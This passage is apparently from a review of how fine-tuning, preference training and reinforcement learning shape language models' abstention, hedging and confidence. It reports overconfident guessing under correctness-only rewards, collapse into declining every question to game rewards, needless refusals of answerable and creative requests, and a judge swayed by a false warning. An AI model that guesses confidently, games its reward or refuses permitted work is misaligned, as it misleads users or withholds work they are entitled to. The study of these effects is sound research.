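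All three models had the same number of refusals in their training data, but only the one whose other examples kept to facts it knew learned to refuse often. Refusals seem to have little effect when the other examples contain facts the model doesn't know. The result comes from one small model and one dataset, and the training answers with fewer known claims were also somewhat shorter.

Later training can also teach a model to decline. For Olmo 3 7B, refusals on the same test rose from 9 after supervised fine-tuning to 200 after preference training and 229 after reinforcement learning.

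### Hedges that match a model's own variability

A model that declines whenever it is unsure withholds plausible answers. In Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, Eikema and colleagues instead teach a model to hedge according to how much its own answers vary. They sample ten answers to each training question and measure confidence in each answer as the share of the other nine that do not contradict it. A fixed list converts this number into words. For example, a confidence between 40% and 55% becomes "possible", and one above 90% becomes "certain". They use another language model to add the hedge to the answer, then train the original model on the result.

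All the answers in this training set, right or wrong, come from the model itself. The method therefore avoids teaching the model facts it doesn't know, and needs no answer key.

Fine-tuning on hedged answers raised the faithfulness score (cMFG) of OLMo 2 13B from 0.52 to 0.78 on PopQA, a set of difficult factual questions. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5. Prompting the model to hedge gave a score of only 0.58. The improvement from fine-tuning carried over to two other question sets, with scores of 0.76 and 0.77. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points. Adding a separate phrase such as "It is likely" after the answer worked less well than putting the hedge in the sentence.

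The resulting wording can be odd. One fine-tuned model replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." Someone who had asked for the director's name might read this as a denial, though the model was offering a weak guess. If a model gave ten different dates for Kalai's birthday, each would have a confidence of zero, and the answer "3 July" would be reworded to say that 3 July is impossible, which is less clear than abstaining.

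The method also doesn't correct consistent errors. If a model miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" the same way in all ten samples, this training would teach it to say it is certain of that count.

### Deleting examples and rewriting them

If certain examples teach a model to answer too readily, deleting them might seem an easy fix. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this in four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They looked for the relevant examples with influence functions, which estimate how a small change in one example's weight would affect the trained model. The influence of example zᵢ on a behaviour f is:

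influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(zᵢ)

∇f is the direction in which changing the parameters would most increase f, ∇L(zᵢ) is the corresponding direction for the example's loss, and H describes the curvature of the total loss. The researchers defined f as the average log-probability of suitable abstentions on 300 separate questions, most of which had no known answer or rested on a false premise. If an example's influence is positive, giving it more weight should make abstention more likely.

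The researchers selected examples from both ends of the ranking, using 2.5% of the training data each time. In one example with a negative influence, the question was whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the answer confidently compared them. The researchers then retrained each model after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight or rewriting their answers.

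Deleting or doubling the selected examples had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Rewriting them was much more effective. Replacing the selected answers with abstentions made the models decline more unanswerable questions, and replacing them with direct answers made the models decline fewer. Both changes had larger and more lasting effects than rewriting the same number of randomly chosen examples. Abstention increased mostly on the two kinds of question used to select the examples, which suggests that the models had not simply learned to refuse everything.

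A likely reason is that after a deletion the model still learns similar behaviour from the other 97.5% of the data, whereas a rewritten answer trains it to do the opposite. Filtering out a few overconfident answers may therefore do little to restore abstention, and developers may get better results by keeping the questions and correcting the answers. Similarly, accidentally filtering out a few good abstentions may do little harm, while replacing them with confident answers could do much more.

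The study does not show what happens when a filter removes every abstention. It also used questions that nobody could answer, so its results may not apply to facts that a particular model lacks.

### Filters that leave only answers

Some standard recipes remove whole classes of non-answers. To build fine-tuning data for its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek sampled several responses to each problem and kept only the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 examples, according to its 2025 report. This filter removes any response that ends in "I don't know" when the problem has a known solution, even if the model had no way of solving it, but it can keep a lucky guess. The responses in the finished dataset may therefore often express doubt during the reasoning but nearly always end with a definite answer.

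Chat datasets can also lose abstentions through filtering. UltraChat 200k, which Hugging Face prepared for its Zephyr models, leaves out dialogues in which the assistant says things like "I don't have opinions", because the assistant sometimes gave these unhelpful replies to factual questions. Filtering by phrase can remove pointless refusals, but a broader list of phrases could also remove honest admissions of ignorance.

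The closest evidence on reasoning data comes from AbstentionBench, where Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning fine-tuning made abstention worse by 24% on average. Abstention also got worse in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training emphasises. The filter's contribution is unknown, because models trained to reason also differ from their counterparts in many other ways, including the problems they are trained on and the length of their responses.

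No published experiment appears to have trained the same model with and without either filter and then compared how often it abstains. A good test would also include a version that keeps the failed problems, with "I don't know" as the answer. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that this would make the model abstain more often on hard problems, but those results come from short factual questions, where a model has less opportunity to work out the answer.

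### How a familiar name can switch off abstention

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chatbot that has learned to decline questions. They traced the activity of "features", internal patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts, and found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question. Features that respond to familiar people and things suppress this group, which allows the model to answer.

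When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name suppressed the model's default of declining, and it answered basketball. When they asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person, the default stayed active and the model declined. They then activated the features for familiar names while asking about Batkin, and the model replied that he plays chess. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation would be, because it changed the model's answer.

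This mechanism can fail when a person's name is familiar to the model but the requested fact is not. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the default, even though the model apparently could not recall a suitable paper. Kalai's name could cause a similar error, since a model may have been trained on many of Kalai's papers but on no text that gives Kalai's birthday.

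The default probably comes from training after pretraining, because learning only to predict text does little to teach a model to decline questions. But the researchers studied a finished model and did not track how the circuit developed, and they note that their method shows only part of the model's computation. It is unclear whether the fine-tuning methods described above strengthen this kind of circuit or work in some other way.

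### Over-abstention after fine-tuning

Methods that teach a model to decline can also make it decline questions it could have answered. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, cite an experiment in which replacing answers the model didn't know with "I don't know" in the fine-tuning data lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA from 45% to 29%.

One cause is that very similar questions can end up with opposite labels. A model might get one capital city right and a similar one wrong, so that one example teaches it to answer and the other teaches it to decline. The other cause is that labels become outdated during training. After Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on facts it knew well, the probability of the right answer rose for 69% of the questions on which it had been below 50%. Some of those questions may have become answerable while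 still labelled "I don't know". To address these problems, the researchers leave out questions on which the model improves in a trial run, and choose the rest by both the correctness and the consistency of the model's answers.

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, also remove doubtful cases. They train a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether it will answer correctly, then fine-tune on only the 25% of questions for which the classifier gives the clearest result. With Llama 3 8B, their method scored 77.1 on TriviaQA on a combined measure of answering known questions and declining unknown ones, compared with 74.4 for a version of R-Tuning. On SimpleQA, the scores were 30.7 and 25.4. These modest improvements suggest that a smaller set with clearer labels can work better than a larger one with many borderline cases.

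Recall Rewrite also increased needless refusals. Judging by the published figures for three question sets, in which half the questions were answerable, the share of answerable questions the model declined rose from 12% to 23%, from 12% to 27% and from 24% to 47%. Not all of these refusals were mistakes, because a small model may not know the answer to an answerable question. The model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of following instructions. Most of those 30 asked for creative writing, where missing facts are rarely a good reason to decline.

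Ordinary instruction tuning may also encourage over-abstention. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three commercial models logic problems whose answer was always true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect. In one case, a model wrote that it was using the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. The extra option had little effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

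Many of these abstentions may have been reasonable. When the researchers removed the extra option and asked the same questions again, the models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If the models guessed whenever they did not know, they knew the answers to only about a third of these questions. They also chose "Unknown" much more often when it was the correct answer. The stronger evidence of a problem is that replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word had almost the same effect.

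Ling and colleagues compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 4 at four sizes to find out where the tendency came from. In the smaller models, the tuned versions were more accurate but chose "Unknown" more often when the correct answer was true or false. The gap largely closed in the two larger models, with 26 and 31 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning examples use the same words for unanswerable questions and merely difficult ones, so a small model may learn to abstain when a question is difficult. They did not test this by changing the examples. A direct test would fine-tune the same base model on two versions of the data, only one of which gave the reason for each abstention.

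## Human preferences and reward models that favour confident answers

After supervised fine-tuning, developers often train a model on judges' choices between two answers, so nobody has to write an ideal one. An annotator comparing "3 July" with "I don't know" as answers to the question about Adam Kalai's birthday may be unable to look up the date, and may pick "3 July" because it at least answers the question. If many annotators do this, the model learns to guess a date instead of answering "I don't know".

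### How confident wording earns reward

A reward model gives each reply a score, r. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters so that the formula gives the judges' actual choices the highest possible probability. The data contains the choices but not the reasons for them, so the score comes to reflect anything that helps predict a choice, including tone and length as well as truth.

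Suppose confident wording adds 0.5 to the score. A confident answer then beats an equally good hedged one about 62% of the time. If judges have an answer key and correctness adds 2, a hedged right answer beats a confident wrong one 82% of the time. But if judges can rarely check the facts and correctness adds only 0.2, the hedged right answer wins 43% of the time.

Training amplifies the gap. Developers train the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its starting point. In the ideal solution, each reply has a probability proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is its score. If β is 1, a model that started out using both wordings equally often ends up using the confident one 62% of the time, the same rate at which the judges choose it. If β is 0.1, the same 0.5 difference in score multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148,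 and the confident wording appears 99% of the time. Even a model that started with 10% confident wording would end with 94%. Real training stops short of the ideal solution, but a mild preference among judges can still lead the model to use confident wording almost every time. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same ideal solution, so leaving out the separate reward model does not avoid the problem.

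### Calibration before and after preference training

The best-known early evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which compared the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the answers A to D with its accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but post-training made its calibration much worse.

This comparison covers everything OpenAI did after pretraining, so it cannot isolate the effect of human preferences. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) comes closer by comparing three versions of the open model Mistral 7B. The pretrained and supervised fine-tuned versions were better calibrated than the version that also went through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. The paper attributes the difference to the loss function, which is a proper scoring rule in the first two stages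 but not in DPO.

Both results concern internal uncertainty, which users don't see. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied the wording of replies from nine chatbots, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Only 5% of answers to plain multiple-choice questions included an expression of certainty or uncertainty. Across prompts that asked for a level of certainty, step-by-step reasoning or both, 20% of replies contained a confident phrase such as "I'm certain" and 14% contained a hedge. About 47% of the answers with confident phrases were wrong.

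Zhou and colleagues compared models from different stages of training. In the GPT-3 family, the pretrained and fine-tuned models used more hedges than confident phrases, and the model trained on human preferences did the opposite. They saw the same reversal between the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 2, although the chat versions had been both fine-tuned and trained on human preferences.

### Hedges in the preference data

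To find the source of this reversal, Zhou and colleagues counted hedges and confident phrases in four datasets that OpenAssistant, an open project, had used to train a reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Confident phrases like "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). The annotators therefore favoured plain statements, which readers tend to take as confident even without such phrases.

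The difference in hedges is small, and dislike of uncertainty may not explain all of it. In the researchers' test of chatbots, 32% of hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of answers with confident phrases. If hedged texts in the preference data also contained more mistakes, annotators could have rejected some of them for the mistakes rather than the hedging.

The reward model's preference was much stronger. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain wording an average score of 4.03, confident phrases 0.82 and hedges −1.86. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged wording means the plain version should be preferred 99.7% of the time. These questions were simple and the wording was short, so the gap may be smaller in longer replies.

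Reward models have a similar bias towards high stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of better and worse replies from RewardBench, a test of reward models, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2" to each reply. When two copies of a reply differed only in this number, the reward models consistently favoured the higher one, for both the better and the worse replies. When the better reply had a low number and the worse reply a high one, the models chose the worse reply much more often than before.

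### Current reward models

Better reward models have not solved the problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the top model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..." on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning questions. Ideally, a reward model would rank a direct right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer.

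The reward models generally made the mistake of ranking confident wrong answers above hedged ones. The leaderboard's top model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer in only 1–10% of cases, depending on the dataset. One other model preferred the hedged version 63% of the time on one dataset. Hedging a right answer also made the reward models less likely to choose it over a wrong one, by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

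These preferences depended little on whether the reward model could identify the right answer. The top model scored the direct version of the right answer above the hedged version in 93–100% of cases when it ranked the direct answers correctly, and in 87–100% of cases when it ranked them incorrectly.

The OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested is the oldest of the five and showed the weakest bias. It preferred hedged wrong answers 27–39% of the time, and hedging lowered its accuracy by 9 points. Its accuracy was already low without hedging, so it had less room to fall. But the comparison gives no sign that the bias fades as reward models get better at ranking answers.

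### AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, both to label preference data and to score finished models. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five such judges on 2,000 answers to factual questions. Each judge received a reference answer and marked the answer being tested as correct or incorrect. The researchers then added hedges to the tested answers without changing their content.

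GPT-4o marked 93% of GPT-4's correct answers as correct when they had no hedges, but only 74% when they did. For the small Llama 3 8B, the share fell from 95% to 48%. GPT-4 Turbo was an exception and marked slightly more answers as correct when they were hedged. Most of the judge models also caught more wrong answers when those contained hedges, but only because of the same bias towards marking any hedged answer as incorrect.

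A judge's bias against hedged answers can reverse a comparison between models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers. A developer who used this judge to choose between two versions of a chatbot could easily discard the more candid one.

People did much better at the same marking task. Nine annotators, each marking 100 answers with the reference answers in front of them, were 87.3% accurate on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. This suggests that the dislike of hedges in older preference data is not a fixed human trait and may depend on whether annotators can check the facts and whether their instructions ask about correctness or general quality. OpenAI's human comparison of GPT-4 with an earlier model, for instance, asked annotators to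 judge whether a response was "what the user would have wanted". That instruction may favour a specific answer over a hedged one, because someone who asks for a birthday usually wants a date.

Access to the facts may not stop AI judges from penalising hedges, since the judges that did so had the same reference answers as the people. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that could inspect the results of a computer task. It confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, but still failed the run after reading a false warning attributed to an expert. It scored the run 0.70 with the warning and 0.99 without it. The warning was a claim of authority rather than a hedge, but the example shows that a judge can check the facts and still base its verdict on something else.

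### When preference training adds caution

Preference training can also make models more truthful or more cautious. GPT-4 improved greatly on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, after training on human feedback, although OpenAI did not check whether test questions had leaked into that training. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that learning from human or AI feedback reduces some hallucinations, including conspiracy theories. Many annotators can recognise such errors, unlike a wrong birthday for a little-known person. A model could therefore repeat fewer popular myths but state its remaining errors more confidently.

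Some models learn to decline more often during preference training, as Olmo 3 7B did in the biography test described earlier. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 could become too cautious on harmless requests, sometimes "excessively hedging", and that vague instructions to annotators could cause such behaviour. OpenAI partly addressed this by having GPT-4 classify replies using a written rubric, so that developers could reward refusals of harmful requests and penalise refusals of harmless ones. This rubric concerned safety, but developers could write a similar one for factual uncertainty.

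AI judges can also reward hedges. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) edited 96 replies from LLaVA 1.5 7B, a model that describes images. They changed phrases such as "there is" to "there appears to be" and added openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image", but kept the underlying claims. All three judges gave the edited replies significantly higher scores and marked fewer of them as hallucinations.

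| Judge | Score, original | Score, reworded | Marked as hallucination, original | Marked as hallucination, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.38 | 2.58 | 56% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.19 | 2.35 | 63% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.13 | 2.29 | 64% | 60% |

The effect carried over into training. In a large dataset of image descriptions labelled by AI judges, preferred replies contained 1.48 times as many hedges as rejected ones. After DPO training on these labels, LLaVA 1.5 7B used 2.3 times as many hedges per reply as before, and "seems to be" became about four times as common. If the preferred replies were also longer, some of this increase could be due to length.

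A model can hedge more without being better calibrated. The judges rewarded hedges that the researchers had added by rule, regardless of whether a claim was right. A model trained this way could say "there appears to be a dog" whether the dog is clearly visible or not there at all, so the hedge would tell users little.

It is unclear why these judges differed from the earlier ones. They are newer, they assessed image descriptions instead of short factual answers, and the rewording combined hedges with a more formal opening. The task may also matter. "Appears to be" makes a false claim weaker, and so less serious to a judge looking for unsupported claims, whereas "I'm not sure" can look like a failure to answer when the judge must mark answers as correct or incorrect. Testing the same hedges with the same judges under both sets of instructions would help separate these explanations.

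### Repairing the reward

Leng and colleagues tried two ways to stop reward models from favouring high stated confidence. The first trains the reward model further, so that the preferred reply in each pair scores higher with a high confidence number and the rejected reply scores higher with a low one. The second leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

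Here r is the score the reply gets when its confidence number is removed, "average" is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to the reward for a reply that scores 1 point above average and subtracts 0.8 for one that scores 1 point below.

The table shows the expected calibration error (lower is better) of Llama 3 8B's stated confidence when it answered directly, without step-by-step reasoning.

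| Training | SciQ (science) | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA | Professional knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.093 | 0.208 | 0.461 | 0.431 |
| Ordinary preference training | 0.068 | 0.173 | 0.425 | 0.408 |
| Same, with some prompts asking for confidence | 0.096 | 0.222 | 0.548 | 0.495 |
| Retrained reward model | 0.027 | 0.121 | 0.399 | 0.385 |
| Adjusted reward | 0.032 | 0.046 | 0.349 | 0.332 |

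Ordinary preference training slightly reduced calibration error on these four tests, partly because the model got more questions right. Error rose when training included prompts that asked for a confidence number, which allowed the reward model's bias towards high numbers to affect training. Both repairs reversed this rise, and accuracy stayed within about 3 points of its level under ordinary preference training.

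The repairs did much less to help users tell right answers from wrong ones. On the same four tests, AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.61 after either repair, where 0.5 is chance. Most of the improvement in calibration error therefore seems to come from lower confidence overall. The adjusted reward may contribute to this weakness. It is linear in s, so it is always highest when the model states 100% confidence for an above-average reply and 0% for a below-average one, never an intermediate value such as 70%. Both methods also use the reward model's or the judges' assessment instead of an answer key, so a persuasive wrong answer can still earn a reward for high confidence.

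Fein and colleagues instead edited the reward model's internal state. To find a direction that represents hedging, they averaged the state over many hedged answers and over the same answers without hedges, then subtracted one average from the other. They removed that direction from the state before the model calculated its score. The penalty in the table is how many percentage points accuracy falls when a right answer contains a hedge.

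| Reward model | Penalty before | Penalty after | RewardBench 2 accuracy before | RewardBench 2 accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 | 26.4% | 24.2% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | 69.8% | 69.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 85.4% | 86.0% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 79.8% | 79.6% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 89.4% | 89.3% |

The edit almost eliminated the penalty with little loss of general accuracy. The reward models also became more selective, usually scoring direct wording higher when they could identify the right answer and hedged wording higher when they could not.

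In Skywork Qwen 8B, a similar edit for the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence raised the correlation between the preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. In Skywork Llama 8B, the same edit at full strength reduced the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, apparently because it removed useful information along with the bias. At half strength, the correlation stayed at 0.35. The researchers did not train a chatbot with the edited reward models, so it is unknown how much its hedging would change.

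Another option is to choose the preferred reply without a judge. Liang and colleagues identified internal features of the image model that respond to the same concept, such as a zebra, in both pictures and words. They scored each reply by the share of its active features that the image also activated, and preferred the higher-scoring reply. DPO on these labels reduced hallucinations more than DPO on an AI judge's labels, in three models and on three benchmarks. The method needs an image to compare with the reply, so it would not help with a text-only question about a birthday.

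Zhou and colleagues suggest training annotators to notice their bias against uncertainty, or swapping some labels in existing data, but warn that swapping could introduce new biases. Developers have already curated preference data to stop reward models from favouring long answers, and Fein and colleagues found that some newer models now penalise long answers instead. The AllenAI model chose the right solution to a mathematics problem over a wrong one 81% of the time when the right one was concise, but only 56% of the time when it was wordy. Preference data that favoured hedges too strongly could similarly produce a chatbot that expresses uncertainty about well-established facts, such as Einstein's birthday.

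## Reinforcement learning that pays only for correct answers

When a program checks answers against a key, confident wording doesn't raise the reward, so reward models' bias toward it has no influence. But the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so it favors guessing even when the guess is almost certainly wrong.

### When a guess pays

If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward under this correctness-only scheme is p for answering and 0 for abstaining. Answering is therefore better whenever p is above zero. Even a blind guess at Kalai's birthday has an expected reward of about 0.003.

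A penalty for errors changes the result. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when

p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 1, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 50%. A penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, call this Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper. In principle, a developer can use it to set the penalty according to how much harm an error would do. The same arithmetic applies to public tests that give abstentions no credit.

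### One training step with eight replies

The formula gives the best strategy when p is known. In practice, a model learns from the rewards for the replies it samples. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples several replies to the same question and subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward to get that reply's advantage. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

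Suppose a model writes eight replies, of which one is correct, five are wrong and two are abstentions. If correct answers earn 1 and all other replies earn 0, the average reward is 0.125. If wrong answers earn −1 instead, the average is −0.5.

| Reply | Number | Correctness-only reward | Advantage | Reward with error penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | +0.875 | 1 | +1.5 |
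| Wrong | 5 | 0 | −0.125 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Abstention | 2 | 0 | −0.125 | 0 | +0.5 |

Under the correctness-only reward, training discourages each abstention exactly as much as each wrong answer, and reinforces the lucky guess. The advantages of the six replies that give an answer sum to +0.25, and those of the two abstentions sum to −0.25. If the model decides whether to answer before choosing an answer, this step makes answering more likely overall, even though five of the six answers were wrong. With the error penalty, the totals are −1 for answering and +1 for abstaining.

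GRPO usually also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the advantage's size but not its sign.

If none of the eight replies in a group is correct, the correctness-only reward is 0 for all of them and the model learns nothing from the group. Eight random guesses at a birthday include a correct one only about 2% of the time. The pressure against abstaining therefore comes mainly from questions that the model sometimes gets right. It can still affect questions that the model almost never gets right if the habit of answering generalizes to them. An error penalty directly favors abstaining on those questions, as long as the model sometimes abstains on them. In a group with six errors and two abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of +0.75.

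### Measured effects on abstention

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rewards in two open models. Its correctness-only version scored errors and abstentions as −1 instead of 0, which makes no difference because GRPO uses only relative rewards within a group. The table shows averages over four sets of factual questions. The last column is the share left after subtracting right and wrong answers.

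| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Correctness-only reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Error penalty of 1 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None added | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correctness-only reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Error penalty of 1 | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

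Models trained with the correctness-only reward almost stopped abstaining. Llama gave about two more wrong answers for every additional right one. Models trained with the error penalty gave far fewer wrong answers than those trained with the correctness-only reward, but Qwen also gave about a third fewer right answers.

A model that stops abstaining can still make fewer errors. When each question came with retrieved documents, correctness-only training again stopped Llama from abstaining, but it raised accuracy from 37.7% to 52.2% and lowered the share of wrong answers from 54.1% to 47.7%. The documents contained many of the answers, so training could improve how well the model used them.

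Mathematics training has a similar effect. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. Every problem ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer, but all four models declined fewer unanswerable questions after training, a loss the researchers call the "hallucination tax". Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The researchers counted only the exact phrase "I don't know" as declining, so a reply that pointed out the missing information without using that phrase would have counted as an answer.

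Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, which OpenAI's o3-mini had created through edits such as deleting a necessary condition. On these problems, "I don't know" earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct.

| Test | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems declined | 8% | 85% |
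| Unanswerable factual questions declined | 9% | 99% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy on AMC 2023 (competition mathematics) | 57% | 50% |

Two of the other models improved about as much, but the smallest declined only 4% of the unanswerable word problems until the researchers raised the share to 30%. The 99% is hard to interpret because the model might also have declined many factual questions it could have answered. The five tests with answerable questions were all mathematical, so they didn't measure this.

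This training teaches the model to recognise faulty questions, but still does not reward it for admitting that it cannot solve a sound one. On an answerable problem, "I don't know" earned 0, however difficult the problem was for the model.

### When abstaining pays too well

Penalizing errors can also make a model abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) reports that rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error can leave a model stuck abstaining early in training, before it has found enough correct answers to learn that answering can earn more reward.

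Che and colleagues explain how a model can learn to decline every question. If its answers lose points on average, declining everything raises its average reward to 0, which looks like progress on a chart of rewards. The model then writes too few answers to learn which ones would have earned points. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model does not prevent this, because as the model abstains more, the penalty's pull back towards answering weakens at the same rate as the reward's influence. Within ten training steps, models in their experiments stopped answering questions that they could still solve. Their theory requires that the choice to answer depends on features shared across questions, so that losses on hard questions also discourage answers to easy ones. The models that Wei and colleagues trained did not collapse in this way.

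Che and colleagues also found that GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel the effect of the penalty the developer chose for wrong answers. Suppose seven of eight replies are abstentions and the eighth is wrong. The wrong reply's advantage is about −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because a larger penalty increases the standard deviation in the same proportion. If the eighth reply is right, its advantage is about +2.65. When answers are this rare, the model learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, even if the developer chose a penalty of 9 so that it would answer only above 90%.

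An even more generous reward for abstaining produced a milder result. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a reply earned 1 if it was correct or explicitly expressed uncertainty, and 0 if it was wrong. By the arithmetic above, a model trained this way should answer only when it is certain. But after training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of factual questions in PopQA and 27.5% of science questions in GPQA, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. The paper's explanation is that keeping confident correct answers and replacing doubtful ones is the smallest change in behaviour that earns a high reward. The outcome therefore depends on the reward, the starting model and how far training changes that model.

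### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

The best-known evidence about reasoning models is the average 24% drop in abstention reported in AbstentionBench. Kirichenko and colleagues calculated it by comparing two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models that developers had built them from. They also tested the open Tülu 3 models just before and after a stage of reinforcement learning on checkable answers. In the table, abstention is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained.

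| Change | Abstention before | Abstention after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B to DeepSeek R1 Distill | 66% | 46% | 78% | 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B to s1.1 | 71% | 43% | 75% | 80% |
| Tülu 3 8B, reinforcement learning stage | 53% | 51% | 74% | 75% |
| Tülu 3 70B, reinforcement learning stage | 67% | 66% | 79% | 79% |

The large drops in abstention are in the two models that developers made by supervised fine-tuning on examples of reasoning. One of them, R1 Distill, imitates replies from DeepSeek's R1, which learned to reason largely through rewards for correct answers. Those rewards may have contributed indirectly to the drop, but so may the filter that removed unsuccessful replies from the examples. The reinforcement learning stage of Tülu 3 directly tests a reward for correctness, and it lowered abstention by only 1 or 2 points. It also barely changed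 accuracy, so it may have been too light to have much effect of any kind.

Results for OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, are also mixed. It abstained on 66% of these questions, close to GPT-4o's 69%, and was more accurate on answerable ones (80% against 75%).

Longer reasoning did not reliably help the models recognise faulty questions. Kirichenko and colleagues made some unanswerable questions by keeping only the final sentence of a mathematics or science problem. When they raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it solved more of the intact problems but abstained on faulty ones equally often or less. It often invented the missing information and solved the resulting problem. At default reasoning effort, o1 abstained on 78% of faulty GPQA questions, compared with 63% at low effort and 60% at high effort. Effort made little difference in mathematics.

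### Stated confidence after correctness-only training

A correctness-only reward also does not reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train Qwen 2.5 7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require information from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the required paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the appropriate level of confidence varied widely between questions. They then asked the model for its confidence on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

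| Test | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Before | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | After | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Six other datasets | Before | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Six other datasets | After | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |

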